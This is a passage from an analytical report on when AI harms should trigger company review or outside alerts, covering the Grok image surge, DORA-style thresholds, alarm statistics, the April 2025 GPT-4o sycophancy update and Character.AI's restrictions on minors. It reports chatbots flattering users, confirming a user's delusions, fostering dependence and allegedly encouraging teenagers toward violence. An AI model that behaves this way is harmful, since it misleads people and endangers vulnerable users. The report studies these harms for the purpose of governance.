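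The chatbot score is open to dispute. Lawsuits blame chatbots for several suicides, and the scale's top level includes death. Whether those deaths count towards the score depends on how sure the assessor must be that the chatbot contributed, and the but-for test seldom gives a clear answer for one user among thousands. Gomez and colleagues suggest also using statistics to check whether a type of conversation leads to harm at a higher rate than normal.

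Clustering changes the result because the assessor scores the combined harm of many incidents instead of the harm to one person. One fake image might score 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues put millions of them at 4 or 5. Flattery by several companies' chatbots could also form a cluster, since the models behave alike despite having no code in common.

However, the study is inconsistent about what clustering achieved. It credits the severity criterion, applied to the combined harm, with catching the Grok case, but elsewhere it attributes both escalations to the spread across borders and calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. The second account matters more for a company. Any popular chatbot is used across borders, so the cross-border criterion can't separate a dangerous product from a safe one, and a company that dropped it would be left with a severity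 criterion that doesn't work for this kind of harm.

Adding small harms together also involves a value judgement, because there is no factual answer to how many humiliated people equal one death. Gomez and colleagues concede this and offer their scale as material for deliberation.

Time limits on clusters can also prevent related cases from being linked. Investigators connected the Russian influence operations months or years after they happened, when a 90-day window would have closed. Tom's decline lasted from January to May, and his sister complained in June. If another user's relatives had complained the previous December, the two cases would not have formed a cluster. A single provider can match only the cases that involve its own technology, so finding the same behaviour across companies takes a central body that receives everyone's reports.

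### Harm in aggregate: the Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where anyone can ask it to alter a picture. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, so its daily average exceeded the total for the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

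Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated in the *New York Times* that 1.8 million of the images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

Gomez and colleagues give a rate of about 6,700 images an hour "at peak". According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), this figure is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The true peak was probably higher than 6,700, because 1.8 million images in nine days averages more than 8,000 an hour.

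Many of the victims were not users of Grok in this report's sense, since other people had typed the requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Among those that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. One victim, a 23-year-old student, had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X but never received a reply, according to The Star.

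A moderator who judged her complaint alone would have seen one offensive picture. X could count the images its own chatbot was posting without waiting for complaints, and a threshold based on that total would have revealed an emergency.

A threshold based only on a rate could have failed here. Bouchaud found that 53% of some 20,000 images from the same week showed people in minimal clothing. If the share was already that high before the surge, the harm per image may hardly have changed while the number of victims multiplied. The measurement period matters too, because a nine-day surge could easily go unnoticed in an annual figure. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

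X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the following week barred requests to the account for images of real people in revealing clothes. The share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit images. A company that counted only the public posts would have concluded that the problem was nearly over.

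### Four faults in current rules

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice and found four faults that could let serious harms go unreported.

Most reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. But a developer may know that someone has stolen a model and never learn what the thief did with it. Some researchers would escalate before any harm occurs if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

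The rules also mostly apply to incidents one at a time, so thousands of moderate harms with the same cause can all fall below the threshold.

Some thresholds use legal terms that staff can't test under pressure. One category in the AI Act covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, an engineer would need a list of those obligations and some measurable sign that the system had broken one. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on such signs before an incident.

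The last fault, which the researchers' own procedure shared, is that the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. Psychological harm from chatbots is always present in many countries, so it always meets the criterion on cross-border spread. A review that starts whenever the harm exists never stops, and people learn to ignore it. But if staff treat the harm as normal, they won't notice when it gets worse.

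### What finance does about harm that never stops

Banks lose money to fraud every day, so their supervisors compare losses with a baseline and act only when the amount, or the speed at which it changes, exceeds a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to set the point at which disruption to each important service becomes intolerable, which it calls an *impact tolerance*.

The usual amount of harm (the baseline) can be higher than the acceptable amount (the tolerance), so a chatbot could stay at its baseline for years while harming far too many people.

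To apply this method to chatbots, Gomez and colleagues would have companies first agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously, and then set tolerances. This order makes sense because even careful readers confuse the current categories. The study itself describes OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users as covering suicidal thoughts, but that figure was for psychosis and mania, and OpenAI counted suicidal thoughts separately.

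The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, has the most precise thresholds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets them out. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of six thresholds. A malicious break-in that may lead to data loss does not need to meet a second threshold.

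DORA doesn't apply to chatbots as such, but its thresholds can be tried on one. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million weekly users makes 112,000 of them more ill each week, a fifth of those who would show signs of psychosis or mania at OpenAI's published rate.

| Criterion | DORA's threshold | The invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 | Over the number, although the share is only 0.014% |
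| Duration | Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime | Over |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries | Almost certainly over |
| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints, among other signs | Over |
| Cost to the firm | More than €100,000 | Probably over |
| Data | Harm to the firm's business or legal compliance through lost or altered data, or a break-in | Not met |

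If the chatbot counted as a critical service under DORA, it would have a major incident every week. DORA's thresholds were written for temporary failures, such as a payment system outage, so reviewers can't use them to tell whether an ongoing problem is getting worse.

Other parts of DORA transfer better. The 100,000 limit exists because a large bank could harm many people without reaching 10%. For a bank with 20 million clients, 100,000 is 0.5%. The Grok case also supports combining a share with an absolute number. DORA treats smaller incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the conditions. Firms must check for repeats every month. A six-month window would suit slow psychological harm better than the 30 to 90 days that Gomez and colleagues propose. Under DORA, firms may also report a threat before it does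 any damage, if it is likely to materialise and its effects could be serious enough.

### An alarm for a rising rate

An invented provider has 10 million weekly users and expects 20 confirmed cases a week in which its chatbot contributed to a psychiatric emergency. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will bring 15 cases and others 26. If the cases are independent of one another, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A common rule sounds an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean:

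20 + 3√20 ≈ 33.4, so the alarm sounds at 34 cases.

Chance alone would produce a week with 34 or more cases about once every seven years. If a new version of the chatbot raises the true rate by half, to 30 a week, the count reaches 34 in only about one week in four, so the alarm takes almost four weeks on average to go off. If the rate rises to 25, the average wait is about 20 weeks.

The rule is slow because it forgets each week's result. A *cumulative sum* keeps a running total of small excesses. The provider chooses a reference value between the expected rate and the rate it wants to detect, here 25. If *x*ₜ is the number of cases in week *t*, the running total is

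*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 25),

and the alarm sounds when *S* reaches 11. Suppose three weeks bring 28, 31 and 30 cases. None reaches 34, but the running total goes from 3 to 9 to 14, and the alarm sounds in the third week. With a true rate of 30, this method has a 73% chance of sounding within three weeks, compared with 59% for the simple alarm. It also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in nine years. The simple alarm is better only at catching a sudden jump in the first week, so a company could reasonably run both.

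Now suppose that the number of users doubles and the chatbot stays the same. The provider should expect 40 cases a week, and an alarm fixed at 34 would sound in about 85% of weeks although no user is in more danger than before. The threshold therefore has to follow use. With *E* users and an expected rate of *r* cases per user, the alarm belongs at

*rE* + 3√(*rE*).

For 20 million users that gives 59 cases. It isn't twice 34, because chance variation grows more slowly than the total.

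A threshold based on a rate can also miss a rise in the number of people harmed. If use grows tenfold and the rate halves, five times as many people are harmed, but no review starts. An absolute limit on the number of cases, like DORA's 100,000 clients, would address this.

The provider must also avoid updating the expected rate too often. Suppose it uses the average of the past eight weeks and harm rises by 2% a week. Each week's count is then only about 9% above the average, which looks like noise, but after a year the weekly count has almost tripled. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. A television report about chatbots might bring in 15 old cases at once, so reviewers should check when each harm occurred as well as when they heard of it.

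### Too many alarms or too few

A company will watch many signs of harm at once, such as delusions, self-harm and eating disorders, each in several countries and age groups. The table shows the effect of different thresholds for a company that watches 50 such series, each with 20 expected cases a week. The last two columns cover a rise from 20 to 30 cases a week in one series.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms across 50 series | Average wait for a real alarm | Extra cases by then |
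|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cases | 1.7 a week | 1.7 weeks | 17 |
| 34 cases | One in 7 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 39 |
| 38 cases | One in 92 weeks | 11 weeks | 112 |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 34 to 29 would prevent up to 22 cases each time a real rise occurred, if the company acted at once. It would also add about 82 false alarms a year. If each one led to a full review, reviewers would spend most of their time on chance variation and would probably start to assume that the next alarm was chance too. With a threshold of 38, reviewers would have almost nothing to review, but more than a hundred extra people would be harmed.

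Regulators have faced the same choice. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final Report on Draft RTS on Classification of Major Incidents* (2024) changed DORA's draft thresholds for clients to reduce the reporting burden, and made an effect on critical services a condition for classifying any incident as major. One of SB 53's definitions, which covers catastrophes, sets a much higher threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That threshold applies to a single incident, so no plausible number of separate suicides would reach it.

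The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how serious the harm is. Eighty-two a year may be acceptable to prevent 22 suicide attempts, but not to prevent 22 nights of poor sleep. The number also depends on what each alarm sets off. At 29 cases, an analyst might spend an hour checking for duplicates and reading a sample of the records. At 34, or after two high weeks in a row, the company could open a governance review. Gomez and colleagues include a similar middle step, an "alert" that passes on a warning without mobilising anyone.

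### Lower thresholds for children and people in crisis

A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid thought may only annoy a healthy user, but it could help put someone like Tom in hospital. The severity scale that Gomez and colleagues used does not account for this difference. It gave the sexualised images of children the same level as those of adults, although the law in many countries treats images of children as a separate and more serious crime. The researchers propose a *vulnerability modifier*, which raises the severity of an incident if the person affected is a child or shows signs of a mental health crisis. They point out that companies already have some of the information this requires. For example, OpenAI estimates users' ages and applies different safeguards to teenagers.

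There is also a statistical reason for lower thresholds. If 10% of the invented provider's cases involve teenagers, it expects two a week in that group. Three standard deviations above two is 6.2, so the alarm would sound at seven cases, three and a half times the normal number. If the true rate doubled to four, the alarm would sound in only 11% of weeks. A uniform rule therefore protects small groups least. An alarm at five cases would catch the doubling in 37% of weeks, but it would also produce a false alarm about every 19 weeks instead of every four years. The extra false alarms seem worth accepting when the harm is to children.

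The case for a modifier for people in crisis is less clear, because almost everyone who comes to harm in a conversation about suicide was already in crisis. The modifier would raise nearly every such case by the same amount, so it wouldn't help reviewers rank them. It would be more useful for harms such as flattery or dependence, which all but a few users cope with.

A modifier also relies on guesses about age and health, which are sometimes wrong and which many users would not want a company to make. If harm to a known teenager counts for more than harm to a user of unknown age, a company might prefer not to learn its users' ages. One remedy is to treat users of uncertain age as children when judging an incident. This needs no extra data but would cause more false alarms.

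### Who should set the baseline

Providers hold nearly all the data needed to calculate a normal rate of harm. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry*, and note that the companies that see the danger first have the least incentive to report it. They also infer from the prevalence figures from OpenAI and Anthropic that the two companies treat those rates as acceptable, though a company can publish a rate that it wants to reduce. Either way, without an outside standard each company in effect chooses its own, and of two companies with the same rate of harm, one could open a review and the other not.

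Financial regulation assigns the job of setting thresholds in two ways. Under DORA, public authorities set the thresholds and the firm applies them, counting its own affected clients. Under the Bank of England's rules, the firm sets its own tolerance. The Bank's approach suits a new kind of chatbot better at first, because the provider may be the only one who knows what can be measured. But setting the tolerance means deciding how much harm the public should bear, and a company that loses money from every review is badly placed to decide that alone. The provider could measure the baseline, and a regulator with clinical advice could set the tolerance.

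That arrangement would still depend on the provider measuring honestly. If its classifier misses half of the delusional conversations, the provider will report half the true rate, and it could stay within its tolerance by making the classifier less sensitive. An auditor could guard against this by checking a random sample of conversations each quarter. When the provider changes its classifier, it could run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks and adjust the baseline by the difference.

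Small providers may see too few cases to calculate a baseline. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies pool totals and trends through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This would not require them to share conversations. Pooled figures would also reveal when a harm is rising at every company, which each might otherwise mistake for a change in its own users.

Agreement on all this could take years. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with provisional definitions and refining them with use. A provider could do the same with its tolerances if it writes them down before the first alarm and records who changes them and why.

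## From alert to decision inside a company

When a case crosses a threshold, someone has to decide what happens to the product. The executives with the power to change a chatbot seldom read complaints, so the company needs a fixed route for cases to reach them from the employees who do. Tom's case, which the duty reviewer A. Shah opened on 10 June, is an example.

### How a case moves through a company

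Shah begins with *triage*, quickly sorting cases by urgency before anyone knows the cause. Tom is in hospital without a phone, so for now the chatbot can't make him worse. The case is still urgent because the version that agreed with him is answering other people, some of whom may be as ill as he was in April.

Shah then rates the severity. Separate ratings take longer than a single score but are more useful, because a single score would hide what isn't known. They cover how badly the episode hurt Tom (severely), whether he is likely to recover (probably), how strong the evidence against the chatbot is (weak so far) and how many other users it may have affected (unknown). NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests in its AI risk playbook that companies keep a database of incidents and near misses, with the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response.

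One named person owns the case until it closes. Without an owner, the safety team may blame the memory feature while the engineers who built it blame the model's training, and each may wait for the other to act. The owner can also order temporary measures, such as turning off memory in conversations about being followed. Such measures are easy to reverse, so they need less evidence than a permanent change.

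Investigators look for the cause and for other users with the same problem. Suppose they rerun Tom's saved conversation, and the results suggest that the memory note was the main reason the chatbot confirmed his suspicions. They also search the logs and find that the chatbot told 140 other users that someone was probably following them. The owner takes these findings to the executive in charge of the product, who decides to have the chatbot store such notes as the user's claims instead of as facts and to have engineers add a filter for delusions. The executive records her reasons, the options she rejected and the date of a follow-up check.

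Waiting to see whether anyone else is harmed is a slow way to check a correction. Suppose the company normally learns of four cases like Tom's a year, or one every three months on average. Even if the correction did nothing, there would be a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of hearing of no case in the next three months. The company would have to wait nine months for that chance to fall to 5% (*e*⁻³).

Investigators get an answer sooner if they measure what the chatbot writes. They can rerun Tom's conversation to see whether the chatbot now confirms his suspicions less often. They can then try several hundred conversations that the engineers have not seen, because a fix can work for one conversation but not for others. Some of the test conversations should involve people who really are being followed, such as a woman with a violent former husband, because a chatbot that doubted everyone would fail them.

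### What a review can decide, and who can order it

A governance review can end in five ways.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The link was probably a coincidence, or every available change would do more harm than good | Reviewers close the case before similar ones arrive |
| New safeguard | A filter, a warning or different training can correct the fault | The safeguard misses cases that don't resemble the first one |
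| Restriction by age or use | The harm falls mainly on one group or comes from one kind of use | People lie about their age or move to a less careful product |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The harm began or grew after an update | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can find an adequate repair in time | Users lose something they rely on |

OpenAI once restricted a use because of worries about dependence. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought it too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do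 what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". By late 2025 it was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

NIST gives more detailed advice on withdrawing a system. A company may need to deactivate a system when the risks exceed what it will tolerate, when it can't repair the system, or when monitoring reveals a danger that nobody can reduce in time. Staff should then preserve the evidence, look for the root cause and set criteria that a repaired system must meet before it goes back into use.

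Someone must have the authority to restrict or stop a system that is harming users. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, sets companies the goal of assigning responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use" (MANAGE 2.4), but it does not specify who should be responsible. That should depend on how urgent the measure is and how easily the company can reverse it. An engineer on call should be able to roll back an update at night, a restriction on a whole age group needs an executive's approval, and a permanent withdrawal probably needs approval from the chief executive or the board. Stopping a system should also be easier than restarting it. For example, one authorised person could stop it, but restarting it would take a second signature from someone outside the product team.

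Deployers have less control than providers. If Tom had used a clinic's assistant, the clinic could have switched it off the same day, but only the provider could have fixed the model or found out whether other clinics had the same problem.

### When the main frameworks call for a reassessment

Under MEASURE 3 of the NIST framework, an organisation regularly tracks existing, unanticipated and emerging risks in its deployed systems, including risks that it can't yet measure well. It also gives users a way to report problems and appeal against a system's results. Under MANAGE 4, it monitors systems after release, has plans for incident response and decommissioning, and tells affected communities about incidents. The framework, which NIST is revising, is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own incident thresholds. A NIST (2026) report on monitoring summarises three workshops and a literature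 review, which produced repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring. Many practitioners evidently find the existing advice too general.

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation, although customers may ask a supplier to hold a certificate. It became a European standard in March 2026. Its rule on corrective action applies after a "nonconformity" (a failure to meet a requirement). According to Cyberday's *10.2*, a compliance-software vendor's summary of the rule, the organisation has to contain the problem, find its root cause, look for similar weaknesses, correct them and verify that the correction worked. Under the rule on risk assessment, summarised in Cyberday's *8.2*, organisations repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever they make or propose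 a significant change. A companion clause covers assessments of a system's impact on individuals, groups and societies. In a comparison of the standard with its own framework, NIST matches both clauses to its goal of tracking risks over time.

ISO's wording leaves a gap for harms that nobody anticipated. If Tom's provider never required its chatbot to avoid confirming delusions, a strict reader could conclude that there was no nonconformity and therefore no duty to correct anything. ISO also counts "generally implied" expectations as requirements, so a company could choose a broader reading. But the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

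Harm is a more explicit reason for reassessment in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. Each signatory keeps a *framework*, which describes how it manages large-scale ("systemic") risks, and a *model report*, which explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable. Serious incidents and near misses are among the grounds for reassessing the framework and updating the report. Those involving a similar model also count, so a death linked to one company's chatbot could give a competitor reason to reassess its own. To update the report, the provider repeats the full risk assessment, and if the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

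Under this commitment, the provider has to update the report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety is "materially undermined". A relapse like Tom's might well count as serious harm to mental health, but a company could argue that one relapse among hundreds of millions of users doesn't undermine that case.

The Code is also voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally obliges providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to track and report serious incidents. CSET explains that companies that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way.

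None of the three frameworks sets a number of injured users at which a company must reassess its system. Under the Code, signatories reassess the framework at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but after an incident they only have to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time". The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026), part of an American assessment framework for AI in criminal justice, has simpler triggers. A vendor should immediately do a new, full assessment if an update changes the system's core functions, if someone applies the system to a new population, or if there is evidence of systematic errors or unexpected behaviour. A vendor can't avoid this assessment by arguing that an error was too small to undermine its earlier conclusions.

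Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for risk among four roles. A provider that adopts the arrangement below is presumed to comply with the rule on responsibilities.

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of product. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
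- *Support and monitoring* belong to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks the process and reports to the board, with outside help where appropriate.

In Tom's case, the head of product would own the response, the chief risk officer would check the risk assessment, and an auditor could later ask why nobody read the flag on 28 March. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibility as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it.

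### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any person did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several senior colleagues investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". A month later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users even more.

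Engineers had created many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an *A/B test*, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day.

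HH did worse in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels to use. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree, in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, the decision-makers may not have received the warning in a form that required an answer.

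OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good quantitative results and what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It relied on the quantitative results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

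The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding rare harm. Suppose 10,000 users had tried HH. At the rate OpenAI later published, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If HH doubled that to 14, the increase could easily be due to chance, and it would hardly affect average satisfaction. The company would also have had to look for such signs, but it was measuring ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

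The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about the flattery. One person jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

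That version, GG, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post-mortem, described it as having "more balanced behavior", but Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to roll back further because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that OpenAI's chief executive had criticised.

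The first post-mortem attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised better training and system prompts, more testing by users before release, broader evaluations, and more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's personality. The second, on 2 May, also examined the decision to release HH, and changed the rules for future releases:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.
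- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Spot checks by experienced staff carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version in an extra "alpha" phase before its release.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The first rule addresses the actual mistake. But the post didn't give testers a veto, set a score that a model must reach, or name the person who decides when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics. A future team under pressure could weigh the same evidence and release the model anyway.

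Over the following months, Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went into hospital. The reporters don't attribute each case to a particular version, so it is unclear from these figures what a longer rollback would have prevented. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested GPT-5 in simulated crises and found that it had improved significantly, except in its responses to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

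### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI lets people create and talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, although eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* gives the year as 2023. His family sued the company in October 2024, and on the same day it introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations. Further lawsuits followed, including one in December 2024 alleging that the chatbots encouraged teenagers to be violent towards their families.

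On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, their daily limit would start at two hours and shrink as the date approached, which gave attached users some time to adjust. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also promised a new system for checking ages and planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that about 10% of the company's 20 million users would leave the app.

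The ban took effect about 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his family sued. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to growing pressure from lawmakers. In its statement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and said it had consulted safety experts and parents.

The company also gave as a reason that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which its first response had not addressed. In 2024 the company had treated the harm as a matter of content, which filters can block. But a teenager can become dependent on a character that never breaks the content rules, and then only a change to the product itself will help. If the company had reviewed in 2024 what harmed Setzer, as well as which messages broke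 the rules, it might have reached the same conclusion a year earlier. However, it would have had less evidence then, and would have had to take chat away from about two million teenagers, some of whom presumably benefited from it.

It is still unclear whether Character.AI's restriction on minors works. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists it as in force since 25 November 2025. An undated guide for parents from Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that Character.AI doesn't verify ages and that users can easily enter a false one. But the guide describes the restriction as still in preparation, so it may predate the new age checks. No published test seems to have measured how many minors still get through, or whether those who left are better off. Some may have moved to companion apps with fewer safeguards.

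The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that the accounts of under-18s would not transfer. The company may not exist long enough to check on the restriction itself, and any later check would fall to the new owner unless a regulator or an outside researcher took it on.

### When those who gain from use judge the harm

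In both cases, the company that judged the harm also earned money from the use that caused it. At OpenAI, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update, when the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. HH looked like the best candidate by that measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure to Hill and Valentino-DeVries by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. Many do, but the share also rises when lonely users can't stop using the product.

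The pressure continued after GPT-5. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", warning employees of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Meta also wanted users to return. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy group's case for stricter law, refers to leaked documents in which Meta trained chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

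This can distort a review even when everyone involved is honest. The evidence that a chatbot harmed someone is usually ambiguous, as it was in Tom's case, and a manager with a growth target has a reason to treat possible harm as unlikely. If she restricts the chatbot, she will see the loss of users on her dashboard within days, but much of the further harm from doing nothing will never come to light, and the rest may take months to appear.

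There are still good reasons to keep the first decision inside the company. The company has the conversations, the old model versions and its own test results, and it can act within hours. OpenAI changed its system prompt three days after the release began, before an outside body could have obtained the logs. Employees also know which change most likely caused a fault, whereas an outsider would first have to learn how the product works.

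The two cases only partly support these arguments. OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public and embarrassing, and it had an earlier version ready. Its better access to data didn't help before the release, because the data it had chosen to collect favoured HH. Character.AI also had access to users' conversations, but took more than a year after the first lawsuit to restrict the central feature of its product. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that internal review works best when the problem is easy to fix, and worst when the harm comes from what makes the product popular.

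One remedy is to separate the roles, as Commitment 8 does with its independent risk executive. But Commitment 8 also puts the executive who owns the product in charge of responding to serious incidents. That makes sense for urgent repairs, because the product team controls the engineers, but the risk executive or the board committee should have the final say on whether the product may stay in use. Regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, as described in NIST's MEASURE 1.3, would also help.

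Separate roles achieve little if the people in them fear for their jobs. The European Commission's chapter therefore lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who can challenge decisions and give information to authorities without retaliation. These are only examples, so a signatory could leave some of them out.

Outside advisers can also help if the company consults them early enough. In 2025, OpenAI formed a council of experts on mental health and human-computer interaction, and planned to ask them how erotic conversations might affect users' well-being. By then OpenAI had already announced that it would allow these conversations, which left the council to advise on how to make them safer.

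Americans for Responsible Innovation distrusts voluntary measures, pointing out that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It wants Congress to impose a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, and to make companies publish the results of their child-safety tests. It cites an October 2026 assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks OpenAI could probably have caught this before release if the law had required a risk assessment. That is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI also ran safety tests before it released HH, and they didn't cover the behaviour that caused problems. Publishing the results would at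 least let outsiders see which harms a company had not tested for.

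## When a company alerts a family or the police

A governance review takes days or weeks, which is too slow for a user who writes at midnight that she will kill herself before morning. She needs someone to reach her that night. The company can try to arrange this before investigators work out whether its chatbot made her worse, because the danger is the same either way.

Some cases need only an alert or only a review. A man whose despair has nothing to do with his chatbot may need help at once, but his case gives no reason to review the product. Tom's case needed only a review, because he was already in hospital when his sister complained. Other cases need both. If staff alert the suicidal woman's sister and then close the file, nobody will check whether the chatbot had been encouraging her and might do the same to other users.

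### From a helpline number to a police referral

The mildest step is a message that offers the user a helpline. Inflection AI wrote its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) to comply with a California law on companion chatbots. Under the protocol, its chatbot Pi acknowledges the user's distress and points to local crisis services. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, a separate detection system displays a banner with helplines or a tool for making a personal safety plan, so the banner doesn't depend on the model detecting the danger. A message shown by mistake does little damage because nobody else learns of the conversation, but a user in real danger can ignore the message.

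According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags possible violence, and trained staff then review the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The table shows when OpenAI tells someone outside the company.

| Who learns of the danger | OpenAI's published criterion | Limits |
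|---|---|---|
| A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager | Trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or possible disordered eating, or OpenAI deactivates the account over violence | Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time |
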